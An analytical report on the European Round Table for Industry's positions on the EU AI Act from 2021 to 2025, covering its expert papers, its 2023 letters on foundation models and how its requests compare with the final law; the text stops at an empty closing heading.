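# The European Round Table for Industry's positions on the EU AI Act, 2021–2025

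## The ERT and the law it set out to change

The European Round Table for Industry (ERT) is a forum of about 60 chief executives and chairs of large companies of European parentage. It lobbies European Union institutions and national governments on issues that matter to big industry as a whole. From March 2021 these included how the EU should regulate artificial intelligence. The resulting Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a regulation that bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others and binds companies in every member state. By 2023 the ERT welcomed the law in principle but wanted it to cover fewer systems and to regulate the large models behind chatbots lightly. Later it also wanted more time.

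### A club of chief executives

The ERT's members are individuals rather than companies, and they join by invitation. ERT (2025) puts the combined revenue of the companies they lead at €2 trillion, their workforce at 5 million and their yearly spending on research and development at €60 billion. ERT (2024) gave the same round figures for a somewhat different list of members, so they are orders of magnitude at best. The ERT's website now gives €3 trillion, 6 million jobs and €120 billion.

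Keith Richardson, the ERT's secretary general from 1988 to 1998, describes it as a club in *Big Business and the European Agenda* (2000), an insider's account, though a fairly candid one. An existing member had to recommend each candidate, and members could not send substitutes to the twice-yearly plenary session. The ERT also turned away the heads of American companies' European divisions, because they could not commit their parent companies. Because members' companies must be European, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have no seat. Mistral, the French model developer, is also absent from the membership list of May 2025.

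The ERT grew out of the slump of the early 1980s, when European carmakers and electronics firms were losing ground to Japanese and American competitors. Seventeen businessmen met in Volvo's boardroom in Paris on 6 and 7 April 1983, at the initiative of its chief executive, Pehr Gyllenhammar, according to HAEU's *European Round Table of Industrialists (ERT)*, a catalogue entry of the EU's historical archives. Two European commissioners, Étienne Davignon and François-Xavier Ortoli, also attended. According to Richardson, both had kept asking, "Who do we talk to when we want to talk to European industry?"

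The members' main grievance was that the common market was still split into small markets. Tariffs between member states had gone by 1968, but national product standards, border paperwork and similar obstacles remained. *The Single Market Project as a Response to Globalisation* (Harryvan, 2020) reports an estimate from inside the Dutch electronics company Philips that its product costs would fall by 10% if those internal frontiers disappeared. In January 1985 Wisse Dekker, the head of Philips, presented a plan called "Europe 1990", with steps for removing border formalities, opening up public procurement and harmonising technical standards and taxes. The ERT endorsed it. About six months later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the white paper that set out the Single Market programme. *The 'Business' of Agenda-Setting in the European Union* (Cowles, 1995) recounts that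 when governments wavered in 1986, a group of ERT chief executives warned them that European industry would invest elsewhere unless they supported the programme.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the ERT brought about. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik credited bargaining between governments and thought the ERT focused mainly on infrastructure projects such as the Channel Tunnel. Cowles (1995), in *Setting the Agenda for a New Europe*, replied that the ERT was "largely responsible" for setting the agenda. Harryvan, who had access to the private archives of two leading campaigners, sides with Cowles, but his own findings suggest the ERT was somewhat less powerful. A team at Philips wrote the plan in four weeks, and the campaign relied on retired statesmen, members of the European Parliament and a Commission president, Jacques Delors, who wanted the same thing.

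This history is a poor guide to what the ERT could expect from the AI Act. In 1985 big business supplied the concrete programme that the Commission lacked. By 2021 the Commission had its own programme for AI, and definitions, annexes and dates remained open. Most of the fight over AI was about these details. Richardson recalls that ERT members disliked sectoral and technical topics, and that they dropped the Single Market from their agenda once they had won the principle, leaving the details to other people.

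### Papers, letters and surveys

The ERT has three main ways of stating a position, and they do not carry the same weight.

ERT's expert papers come from working groups. An ERT member chairs each group, which consists of company specialists and the "associates" whom members nominate to work on their behalf. The Digital Transformation Working Group wrote the two papers that deal with AI regulation at length, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Expert papers are detailed, and no chief executive signs them. In Richardson's time, members had to agree with an ERT report overall, though not necessarily with every recommendation.

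The ERT's letters are shorter and come from its leadership. It sent two about the AI Act to members of the Commission in 2023. *Views of the European Round Table for Industry on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) went to Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager on 20 July, and a second letter (ERT, 2023) went to Vice-President Věra Jourová on 24 November. The members themselves had discussed AI at their plenary session in Stuttgart eleven days before the November letter, which probably comes closest to a collective view of the chief executives.

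The ERT also surveys its members and uses the answers in its publications, including *The Digital Transformation of Industry* (2024). Such a survey can show that executives consider a rule burdensome, but not how large the burden is, and the respondents have a stake in the answer.

Jean-François van Boxmeer, chairman of the telecoms company Vodafone and previously chief executive of Heineken for 15 years, signed both letters as chair of the ERT. ERT (2022) announced his election in May 2022, and ERT (2026) announced his replacement by Jonathan Symonds of the drugmaker GSK four years later, so he led the ERT for most of the period this report covers. Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP, signed the July letter as chair of the ERT's Digital Transformation Committee. Aiman Ezzat, chief executive of the French consulting and IT services firm Capgemini, had taken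 over the committee by November and signed that month's letter. He still co-chairs the committee's successor with Roy Jakobs of Philips, according to ERT's *Tech, AI & Data* page.

Klein and Ezzat both run companies that sell digital technology, which is not typical of ERT members. Members such as Shell, Nestlé, L'Oréal, ArcelorMittal, Maersk and BMW mostly use AI to run their operations or build it into their products. In 2021 the working group gave examples such as software that finds faults in telephone networks, remote monitoring of chronic patients at home, and machine learning that tunes gas turbines and cuts their nitrogen oxide emissions by 15–20%. ERT's *Harnessing Generative AI for Europe's Industrial Future* (March 2025) also covered office work, programming and customer service. Umberto Agnelli of Fiat once defended the ERT's campaign for roads and railways by pointing out that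 some members made infrastructure equipment but all of them used it, and much the same is true of AI.

A company that mainly uses AI wants a law on AI to leave out ordinary software and to make suppliers hand over the information it needs to comply. If it makes cars or medical scanners, it already answers to product-safety authorities and does not want a second set of checks. A company that sells AI also wants ordinary software left out, but it has reason to be cautious about the information requirement, since it would have to provide the information. The ERT had to find positions that both kinds of company could accept.

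### What the Act requires, and of whom

The EU passed the AI Act as a Single Market measure, under the treaty article on improving the functioning of the single market (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, European Parliamentary Research Service briefing). This gave the ERT a reason to support the law, because its oldest cause is one set of rules for the whole of Europe.

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, the indiscriminate scraping of photographs to build face-recognition databases and, except for medical or safety reasons, the use of AI to infer employees' emotions at work.

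The rules on high-risk AI systems matter most to industry. A company may put such a system on the market only if the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III of the Act lists these uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and policing. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

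A system can also be high-risk because of the product it is part of. EU law already requires an outside body to check many lifts, machines and medical devices before sale. (Such a check is called a conformity assessment, whether the maker or an outside body does it.) AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside check, or is itself such a product. Annex I lists the relevant product-safety laws. Cars, trains and aircraft are in a separate part of that annex, and the Act's requirements apply to them only through changes to their sectoral rules, which matters to companies such as BMW and Airbus.

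Transparency duties apply more widely. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, synthetic images and audio must carry a machine-readable mark, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. Most other AI, such as spam filters, carries almost no duties under the Act.

These duties depend on whether a company is the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses the system in its work. (The drafts called the deployer the "user".) Suppose a carmaker buys software that ranks job applicants. The software company is the provider. It must write the documentation, carry out the conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database and watch for problems after the sale. The carmaker, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs and tell applicants that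 the system is being used. But if the carmaker substantially modifies the software or puts its own name on it, it becomes the provider. A manufacturer that sells a scanner containing high-risk AI under its own brand is a provider from the start. Many ERT companies are therefore providers of some systems and deployers of others.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which are trained on broad data and can serve many purposes, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Some drafts called them foundation models. Providers must document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

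Fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, a month after the ERT's first expert paper. The Council, where national governments sit, adopted its General Approach, or negotiating position, in December 2022 (Clifford Chance, *The EU AI Act*, 2023), about a week after ChatGPT was released.

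Parliament had longer to react to it. The position it adopted on 14 June 2023 defined foundation models and added an article on their providers' duties, covering testing, data, documentation and registration. It did not class the models as high-risk by default, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed meetings, known as a trilogue. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) describes a deadlock on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, two weeks after the ERT's second letter. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

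"Annex I" changed meaning between the 2021 proposal and the final Act, which can mislead anyone comparing the ERT's papers with the law. In the proposal, Annex I listed the techniques that counted as AI, from machine learning to plain statistical methods. The negotiators dropped that list, and Annex I of the final Act instead lists the product-safety laws described above, which the proposal had put in Annex II. The ERT's July 2023 complaint about "simple" techniques in Annex I refers to the old list, while Niestadt uses "Annex I systems" to mean AI systems in products.

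Entry into force did not mean that companies had to comply at once. The calendar first enacted ran over three years:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on providers and deployers to make sure their staff understand AI well enough |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including high-risk systems under Annex III and the transparency duties |
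| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in products under Annex I (final Act); GPAI models that were on the market before August 2025 |

The EU set the dates for the high-risk rules on the assumption that harmonised standards would be ready in time. These are European technical standards that translate a law's general requirements into engineering terms, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, a manufacturer has to work out for itself what, for example, "appropriate" accuracy means for its product, and risk being wrong. The standards were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

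## The expert papers of 2021 and 2023: which AI systems should be regulated

When the ERT's Digital Transformation Working Group wrote its first paper on AI, in March 2021, the Commission had not yet published a draft law. The group was responding to the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which set out options for regulating AI, and hoped that the EU could mostly do without new rules. By the second paper, in March 2023, a general AI law was almost certain, and the debate was now about how much software it would cover.

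### March 2021: amend the old laws first

The ERT supported the White Paper's aims but warned against "rushing into over-regulation". It asked the Commission to start with existing EU laws in areas such as product safety, liability, data protection and discrimination, and to amend them where they did not adequately cover AI. It thought most industrial uses needed no new rules because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Machinery Directive and similar laws already covered them.

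It also asked the Commission to consider leaving out business-to-business uses. The ERT reasoned that two companies can deal with the risks in a contract, and that companies selling high-risk AI to consumers would pass their legal obligations on to suppliers anyway. This is plausible for a turbine maker and a power company, but it works badly for hiring software, which one business sells to another and which may harm a job applicant who has no part in the contract. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ERT wanted the law to separate technical uses, such as preventive maintenance, from AI with a "direct impact on citizens/consumers". Hiring software would fall under the law by that test, but a business-to-business exemption would leave it out.

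The ERT opposed new conformity assessments before products reach the market, mainly because they could delay launches. It preferred self-assessment, like the data protection impact assessments that companies already carry out under the GDPR. It wanted any certificates for high-risk AI to cover a company's development process, so that a new version of a product would not need a new certificate.

Finally, the ERT wanted every risk assessment to include the risk of not adopting AI. Its example was the self-driving car. People argue about the life-and-death choices such a car might face, but the technology could prevent a great many deaths. A rule that keeps a safer product off the market does harm people. But the manufacturer usually supplies the estimate of the benefit, and the people who benefit may not be the ones at risk. Hiring software, for example, saves the employer time, but its mistakes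 harm applicants.

### March 2023: a smaller high-risk category

The Commission's April 2021 proposal went against most of this. It covered all sectors in a single regulation, made no exception for business-to-business uses, and required a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before sale.

ERT is not known to have commented on the proposal in detail over the next two years. Its *European Competitiveness and Industry Benchmarking Report 2022* (2022), a set of 64 indicators, devotes one line to the Act, a request to limit "potentially adverse consequences, including administrative burden". Other lobbies were more active. In October 2021, the employers' confederation BusinessEurope called for a tighter definition of AI and a more selective Annex III in *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021). Fourteen industry organisations later sent Parliament similar requests, as Mangin reports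 in *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*.

By March 2023 the ERT had made considerable concessions. It welcomed the proposal's "risk-based approach", no longer asked for a business-to-business exemption and accepted conformity assessments for high-risk systems. But it wanted fewer systems in the high-risk category and less paperwork for those that remained. The Council had adopted its General Approach three months earlier, and Parliament had yet to vote. Much of the paper therefore praises the Council's text, presumably for Parliament to read.

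The proposed AI Act defined an AI system as software that uses a technique listed in its Annex I and generates outputs such as predictions or decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council document with member states' comments. The ERT wanted "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation methods" removed from that list because practically all digital technology uses them.

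The criticism of the proposal's broad definition of AI was about half right. An ordinary sales forecast could have counted as AI, but that alone would have placed almost no burden on the company, since the heavy duties applied only to high-risk uses. The definition mattered where old methods had sensitive uses. An electricity company might have had to treat optimisation software it had run safely for decades as high-risk AI. But a bank can also use a simple statistical model to refuse a loan, and the age of the method doesn't make the refusal less serious for the customer.

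The ERT's alternative was vaguer than the list. It wanted AI to mean only software that is "genuinely intelligent, more complex and has the ability to learn", and it is hard to see how an inspector would apply the first two criteria. The third would have excluded systems built on hand-written rules, which the ERT had counted as AI in 2021 when it quoted the definition by the Commission's expert group. The 2023 paper also called for a definition "broad enough to encompass all variants and iterations of this technology", in the same passage that asked legislators to delete all mention of general-purpose AI. The narrow and broad definitions are compatible only if simple statistics is not a variant of AI, which was the point in dispute.

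The General Approach, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), had already deleted Annex I and limited AI to machine learning and "logic- and knowledge based approaches". The final definition, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, names no techniques. It covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that a system can be covered even if it does not learn in use. The list that the ERT opposed is gone, but whether a simple statistical model counts as AI now depends on how "infers" is interpreted.

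**Annex III.** The ERT objected to treating every application in an area such as employment or critical infrastructure as high-risk. It wanted to keep only listed uses whose malfunction would directly harm people and in which no human takes the final decision. It also opposed some members of Parliament who wanted blanket bans, and gave the example of a system that detects aggression or stress on trams so that staff can step in early. (The final ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and education, so it would not reach tram passengers.)

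The Council of the European Union had deleted three uses from Annex III, including the detection of deepfakes by police, and added life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure. The infrastructure entry concerns the telecoms companies among the ERT's members, though it covers only AI that serves as a safety component. In 2021 the ERT had classed remote network management as purely technical.

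The ERT wrote that providers and users should have responsibilities that match their competence and should share the documents each needs to comply. It endorsed Article 23a of the General Approach, which sets out when another company takes over the provider's duties. It did not specify which documents a provider must hand over, the question most likely to divide members that sell AI from members that buy it.

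Many of the other requests were about duplicate obligations. A company might have to report one incident to several authorities under different thresholds, run a separate quality management system for AI alongside its existing one, or pay penalties under both the GDPR and the AI Act. The ERT also called it unrealistic to require data sets that are complete and free of errors. This was a fair complaint, and the Council had already softened the requirement with the words "to the best extent possible".

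The ERT wanted rules under which companies' in-house bodies could carry out conformity assessments, and it opposed the mandatory registration of AI systems. But it asked legislators to limit third-party assessments to AI in products and the systems "listed in Annex III". The Commission's proposal already let most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, an option that BusinessEurope had welcomed. Read literally, the ERT's request would have allowed more third-party assessments than the Commission had proposed.

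### A tool that filters job applications

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a post and buys software to rank them. A recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview. Whether the software counts as high-risk depends on the version of the law.

The 2021 proposal classed AI systems that rank job applications as high-risk, regardless of how much weight the recruiter gave to the ranking. Annex III included AI for "screening or filtering applications", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, a labour-law critique.

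The General Approach of the Council of the European Union added an exception for Annex III systems. Such a system is high-risk "unless the output of the system is purely accessory" to the decision and is therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. A recital gives document management and translation for information as examples of accessory tasks, and adds that profiling should not typically count. Software that files job applications would therefore have been exempt, but software that ranks them almost certainly would not, because it influences who gets an interview.

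The ERT welcomed the exception but feared that it was too narrow, since a system with any influence on a human decision might still be high-risk. Under its amendment, a listed system would count as high-risk if what it produced "significantly determines the relevant action or decision". This replaced "unless" with "if", so a listed system would be outside the high-risk category until somebody showed that it belonged there. It also raised the threshold from any real influence to a decisive one. The employer in the example could argue that the software does not significantly determine the decision, because the recruiter reads widely and often departs from the ranking.

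As printed, however, the amendment's "if" clause continues with the words "and is not therefore likely to lead to a significant risk". These words come from the Council's text, where they describe the systems that escape regulation, but in the ERT's amendment they describe the systems that the law catches. Read literally, the amendment would have regulated hiring software that determines decisions only if the software was unlikely to lead to a significant risk. This is plainly a drafting slip, as the paper's main text shows the opposite aim. A version among member states' comments published by the Council of the European Union words the condition correctly, requiring that the output is not purely accessory "and may therefore lead to a significant risk". Still, the amendment was the only full legal text that the ERT offered in either paper.

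The negotiators kept the Council's starting point. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 25 September 2023 that sets the institutions' positions side by side, treats listed systems as high-risk by default. A provider could claim an exemption for a narrow procedural task, for a task that only confirms or improves an accessory factor in a human assessment, or for preparatory work. The provider would still have to document its reasons and register the system, and authorities could check at random. Systems that carry out profiling would always be high-risk.

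The final Article 6(3) follows this plan, with four conditions instead of three. It exempts a system that does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Under Recital 53, such a system has no impact on the substance of the decision, which is much closer to "purely accessory" than to "significantly determines". Software that turns CVs into a uniform table can qualify for the exemption. Software that ranks applicants by their likely performance is still high-risk, as it was in 2021, because such ranking is profiling. This holds even if the recruiter reads the applications carefully.

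### Is a human decision enough?

Trade unions and labour lawyers thought even the proposal was too weak. The German trade union confederation DGB wanted all AI that affects employees to be classified as high-risk and, in principle, assessed by a third party. Wolters Kluwer published the view that high-risk status was right for AI at work but "far from being sufficient" to protect workers. They argued that the scope should be broad because job applicants cannot inspect the software or negotiate over it, and often cannot find out that it exists.

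The ERT argued that adequate human involvement and oversight are enough to avoid significant risks. But oversight does not happen automatically. Recruiters with 2,000 applications buy ranking software to avoid reading them all, and nobody reviews the applicant ranked 1,700th. The General Approach also warned of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The ERT's position is also circular. The duty to design a system so that people can oversee it applies only to high-risk systems, so if human oversight takes a system out of that category, the law no longer requires the oversight that justified the exemption.

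The ERT and civil society groups similarly disagreed over registration. Civil society groups wanted deployers as well as providers to register high-risk systems, according to *Investor Statement Sign-on*, an undated appeal for investors' signatures. The ERT saw no need to depart from the EU's usual procedures for products. Unlike a lift or a machine, however, software that ranks people is invisible to them. Registration matters even more when providers decide for themselves that they are exempt, because without it an authority may never learn that there was a decision to check.

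### The investment gap and the €2.7 trillion

Both papers argue for light rules on the grounds that Europe is behind in AI, that AI is worth a great deal, and that burdensome regulation would put Europe further behind. The figures support the first two claims better than the third.

In 2021 the ERT used McKinsey's figures for AI investment in 2016: about €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America. In 2023 it used figures for venture capital in 2020: $3.5 billion in the EU, $19.8 billion in China and $45.2 billion in the United States. These are different measures of different regions in different currencies, so they do not show how fast the gap grew. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence*, which is based on the same commercial database as the 2020 figures, reports that the data missed some deals and needed some extrapolation.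 Venture capital is also only part of total AI investment. The European Commission's *AI Watch Index* (2022) estimates that total EU investment in AI grew 39% between 2018 and 2019, but that the EU still trailed the United States and China.

The gap is real, but it opened before the Commission proposed the Act, so the Act cannot have caused it. ERT's benchmarking report contains a hint that rules were not the main reason. Switzerland, Norway and the United Kingdom together attracted $6.6 billion of venture capital for AI in 2020, nearly twice the EU's total, in a year when the United Kingdom still applied EU law. The report attributes Europe's weakness in venture capital to a low-risk culture and poor access to capital.

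Both papers quote McKinsey's estimate from February 2019, which does not measure the effect of regulation. If Europe developed and spread AI in line with its existing assets and digital position, the technology could add €2.7 trillion, or 20%, to its output by 2030. Catching up with the United States would add a further €0.9 trillion, for a total of €3.6 trillion.

Neither paper estimates how much the Act would slow adoption or what compliance would cost even a single company. Even a small slowdown could be expensive, since 1% of €2.7 trillion is €27 billion, but the ERT would need some estimate of the slowdown to make that argument. The ERT also expected a harmonised law to bring legal certainty and consumer trust, which should speed adoption up, and its papers give no way to tell which effect is larger.

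### The requests and the final text

The table compares the ERT's main requests with the Act as adopted in 2024. A match does not prove that the ERT influenced the Act, because the Council had dropped the list of techniques and softened the data requirement before the ERT's second paper appeared, and other business groups had made much the same requests.

| ERT request | Paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
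| Amend existing laws before making a new one | 2021 | No. The Act is a general regulation, though it reaches cars, trains and aircraft through their own sectoral rules |
| Consider leaving out business-to-business uses | 2021 | No exemption |
| Count the risk of not adopting AI | 2021 | In part. The Commission must consider benefits when it changes Annex III |
| No new conformity assessments before sale | 2021 | No. High-risk systems need one |
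| Remove statistical and search methods from the definition of AI | 2023 | Mostly. The list of techniques is gone, but a system need not learn in use to count as AI |
| Treat Annex III systems as high-risk only if they significantly determine a decision | 2023 | No. They are high-risk by default, with narrow exemptions and none for profiling |
| Divide duties between provider and user | 2023 | Yes |
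| Avoid duplicate obligations | 2023 | In part. Manufacturers can combine some AI documents and procedures with those for product safety |
| Drop the demand for error-free, complete data | 2023 | Yes. Data must meet this standard "to the best extent possible" |
| Allow in-house conformity assessment | 2023 | Yes for most Annex III systems, as in the 2021 proposal |
| No mandatory registration | 2023 | No. Providers must register most Annex III systems, including those they consider exempt |

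## The letters of 2023: foundation models in the final negotiations

In March 2023 the ERT wanted the AI Act not to mention general-purpose AI. By November it wanted the Act to require the makers of such models to provide information about their data and tests. It opposed heavy obligations on the models throughout, but most of its members build on other companies' models or buy products that contain them, so they need this information.

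### From March to July

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, successive Council presidencies added them. A Slovenian draft of 2021 covered such AI only when someone put it to a regulated use. The French draft imposed some duties if the AI could be used in a high-risk system, and the Czech draft imposed all the high-risk requirements. According to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed in March 2023 to classify as high-risk systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT.

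In its second expert paper, published that month, the ERT called the debate about GPAI "a distraction" from unsettled matters such as the definition of AI. It asked legislators to delete every reference to GPAI, arguing that any AI system is general until somebody applies it to a purpose. But much industrial AI, such as software trained to find cracks in turbine blades, has a purpose from the start.

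The ERT also wrote that the Act should not exempt GPAI providers, which is hard to reconcile with deleting every mention of them. The high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose, and a general model has none. A group of AI researchers had criticised the Commission's original draft for this reason. According to the Mozilla Foundation, which took part in the group's policy brief, the draft effectively exempted GPAI developers from several requirements. Deleting the new provisions would have restored that exemption.

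Parliament dropped the idea of labelling all such systems high-risk but included Article 28b in the position it adopted in June. The article would have required providers of foundation models to show how they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever the model's eventual use. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

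Van Boxmeer and Klein wrote to Vestager on 20 July, five weeks later. Most of their letter concerned the scope of the high-risk rules, and they also asked for a 36-month transition period. On generative AI, the ERT warned that "overly demanding requirements" could hinder or even prevent innovation, and asked negotiators to keep to the risk-based approach. It no longer asked for deletion, but it did not specify which duties in Article 28b were too demanding. In a friendly tone, the signatories wrote that "Europe needs rules to govern this new technology" and welcomed work with the G7 and the United States on a voluntary code of conduct.

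Vestager sat in the Commission, which has no vote on the final text, but the ERT announced that it was sharing the letter with the "co-legislators", meaning Parliament and the Council. In the letter, the ERT called it crucial "to achieve a fair balance by preserving our EU values". *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, a German industry paper from September 2023, has almost the same sentence. One text probably borrowed from the other, or both drew on a common draft.

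### The November deadlock

In October the negotiators seemed close to a two-tier compromise. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. It would have required every foundation model provider to document the model's abilities and limits and show compliance with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks and accept audits, Taylor Wessing reports. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

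Then France, backed by Germany and Italy, opposed any binding rules for foundation models. The French and German governments feared for their own model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told the privacy association IAPP that when he left the room, he would have put the chances of a deal at "maybe 0% or 10%".

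The three governments then agreed on a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have to write model cards, short descriptions of a model. The governments would consider sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a further impact assessment, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). A Parliament official told Euractiv that this was "a declaration of war". On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the two tiers but weakened the duties.

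Van Boxmeer and Ezzat sent the ERT's second letter five days later, to Jourová, the vice-president for values and transparency. The ERT repeated that Europe needed rules and that it welcomed the Act, but objected to stricter obligations for foundation models and GPAI because they would regulate "the technology being used" and not the risk of a particular application. The three governments had just written that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such".

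The ERT wanted the Act to oblige providers of foundation models to share the "necessary information" with downstream developers and deployers, including information on the data, its preparation, the model's parameters and the evaluation tests. It presumably meant facts about the parameters, since the parameters themselves are the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and sharing them would mean handing over the product. The ERT did not ask for codes of conduct in place of law, and it wanted a firmer duty to share information than the three governments did. Its position had also changed since March, when it wanted providers and users of AI systems to exchange documents but opposed any specific obligations for GPAI providers.

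### Risk in the use and risk in the model

The ERT argued from the fact that one language model can do very different jobs, such as summarising the minutes of a meeting or ranking job applicants. A bad summary does little harm, but a bad ranking can keep somebody from getting a job, and the Act already put heavy duties on that use. Extra duties on the model would also apply when it summarises minutes, where they would protect hardly anyone. Providers would pass on the cost to the companies that build on the model, or not offer it in Europe. The ERT pointed out that most large models already come from outside the EU, so its members could lose access to tools they cannot easily replace.

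This is a good argument about harms that arise from the setting in which a company uses AI, but it is weaker when the fault is in the model. For example, the software company that sells the carmaker its hiring tool may have built it on another company's language model. If that model has learned to rate women's CVs lower, the same bias may appear in every hiring tool built on it. The software company can test for the bias and try to correct for it, but it did not choose the training data and usually cannot retrain the model.

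Jascha Bareis made this reply in Verfassungsblog in December 2023, arguing that security gaps and biases in a foundation model spread to the applications built on it. He said the three governments' plan would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of downstream users. Many of the ERT's members are downstream users, so if Bareis was right, the ERT's opposition to duties on models went at least partly against those members' interests.

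Regulating uses also depends on users obeying the law. A fraudster who has a model write convincing emails in a bank's name will ignore the rules, but the model's maker is better placed than most to make such misuse harder. Legislators can also only list the uses they foresee. In its July letter, the ERT itself described some of AI's risks as "as yet unknown", which is a reason to test powerful models before anyone knows what they will be used for.

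By demanding information, the ERT conceded a good part of this reply. A software company needs the information only because the model's maker alone knows some of the facts that bear on the risk. To share test results, the maker must first run the tests, usually before it knows who its customers will be. So in practice the ERT was asking for a duty on the model.

The ERT could answer that the duty still serves the regulated use, much as a supplier of brake parts gives a carmaker the data it needs for vehicle approval, but such a supplier is also expected to fix a faulty part. The ERT conceded that the maker of a model has the knowledge, but did not accept that it should reduce the risk. Its proposal would require the maker to disclose a weakness but not to correct it, and informing customers does nothing about the fraudster.

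The ERT offered no evidence on whether such duties would drive providers away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in 2023 that the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, but later took this back.

### The executives' open letter and the trade associations

The ERT was more moderate than some of its members. On 30 June more than 150 executives published an open letter against Parliament's text (Fortune, 2023). Its initiators included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, and René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus. Mistral's three founders signed it, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

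In the open letter, the executives wrote that the draft would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty" without dealing effectively with the challenges ahead. They wanted the law to state only broad principles for generative AI and leave the rest to an expert regulator. Yet they also called for safety testing before new models are introduced, which the ERT's letters do not request, and wrote that such requirements "must be enforced".

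Five of the business leaders on the attendance list that ERT (2023) published for its November plenary had signed the open letter:

- Leonhard Birnbaum of E.ON
- Aiman Ezzat of Capgemini
- Christel Heydemann of Orange
- Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom
- Jim Hagemann Snabe of Siemens

Peter Herweck of Schneider Electric also signed, and the ERT listed him as a member in June 2024. People from Engie, Airbus and Heineken signed too, but they were not the people who represented those companies in the ERT. Van Boxmeer and Klein did not sign.

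Only a small minority of ERT members signed the open letter, though one of them, Ezzat, later signed the ERT's November letter. A warning about companies relocating outside Europe appears in both of these letters but not in the July letter, which Klein signed. The change of signatory and the deadlock may each have contributed to this difference.

The day before the ERT's second letter, the trade association DigitalEurope and its national counterparts published a joint statement, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). It supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency and argued that nobody can measure whether a model is "very capable". Like the ERT, the associations wanted information to flow along the value chain, but they wanted the Act to let companies allocate responsibilities among themselves. The ERT wanted a legal obligation, which is more useful to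 a company that buys from a much larger supplier and has little power to negotiate.

DigitalEurope, unlike the ERT, also gave a figure for costs. It put compliance at well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees that places one AI-enabled product on the market. Because this figure covers product compliance, it is little guide to what duties on foundation models would cost. It could even be an argument for such duties, if better information from the model's maker reduced the small company's costs.

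The German AI Association (2023), whose members include both developers and users of models, gave a better argument for the ERT's demand than the ERT did. It wrote that without enough documentation, companies that use a model for high-risk purposes face a liability they cannot manage. Some will not adopt the technology, and others will turn to the few developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal costs. Weak duties could therefore hurt the small European developers they were meant to protect. The association also warned against forcing those developers to reveal trade secrets, which the ERT did not discuss.

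### What critics of the lobbying could show

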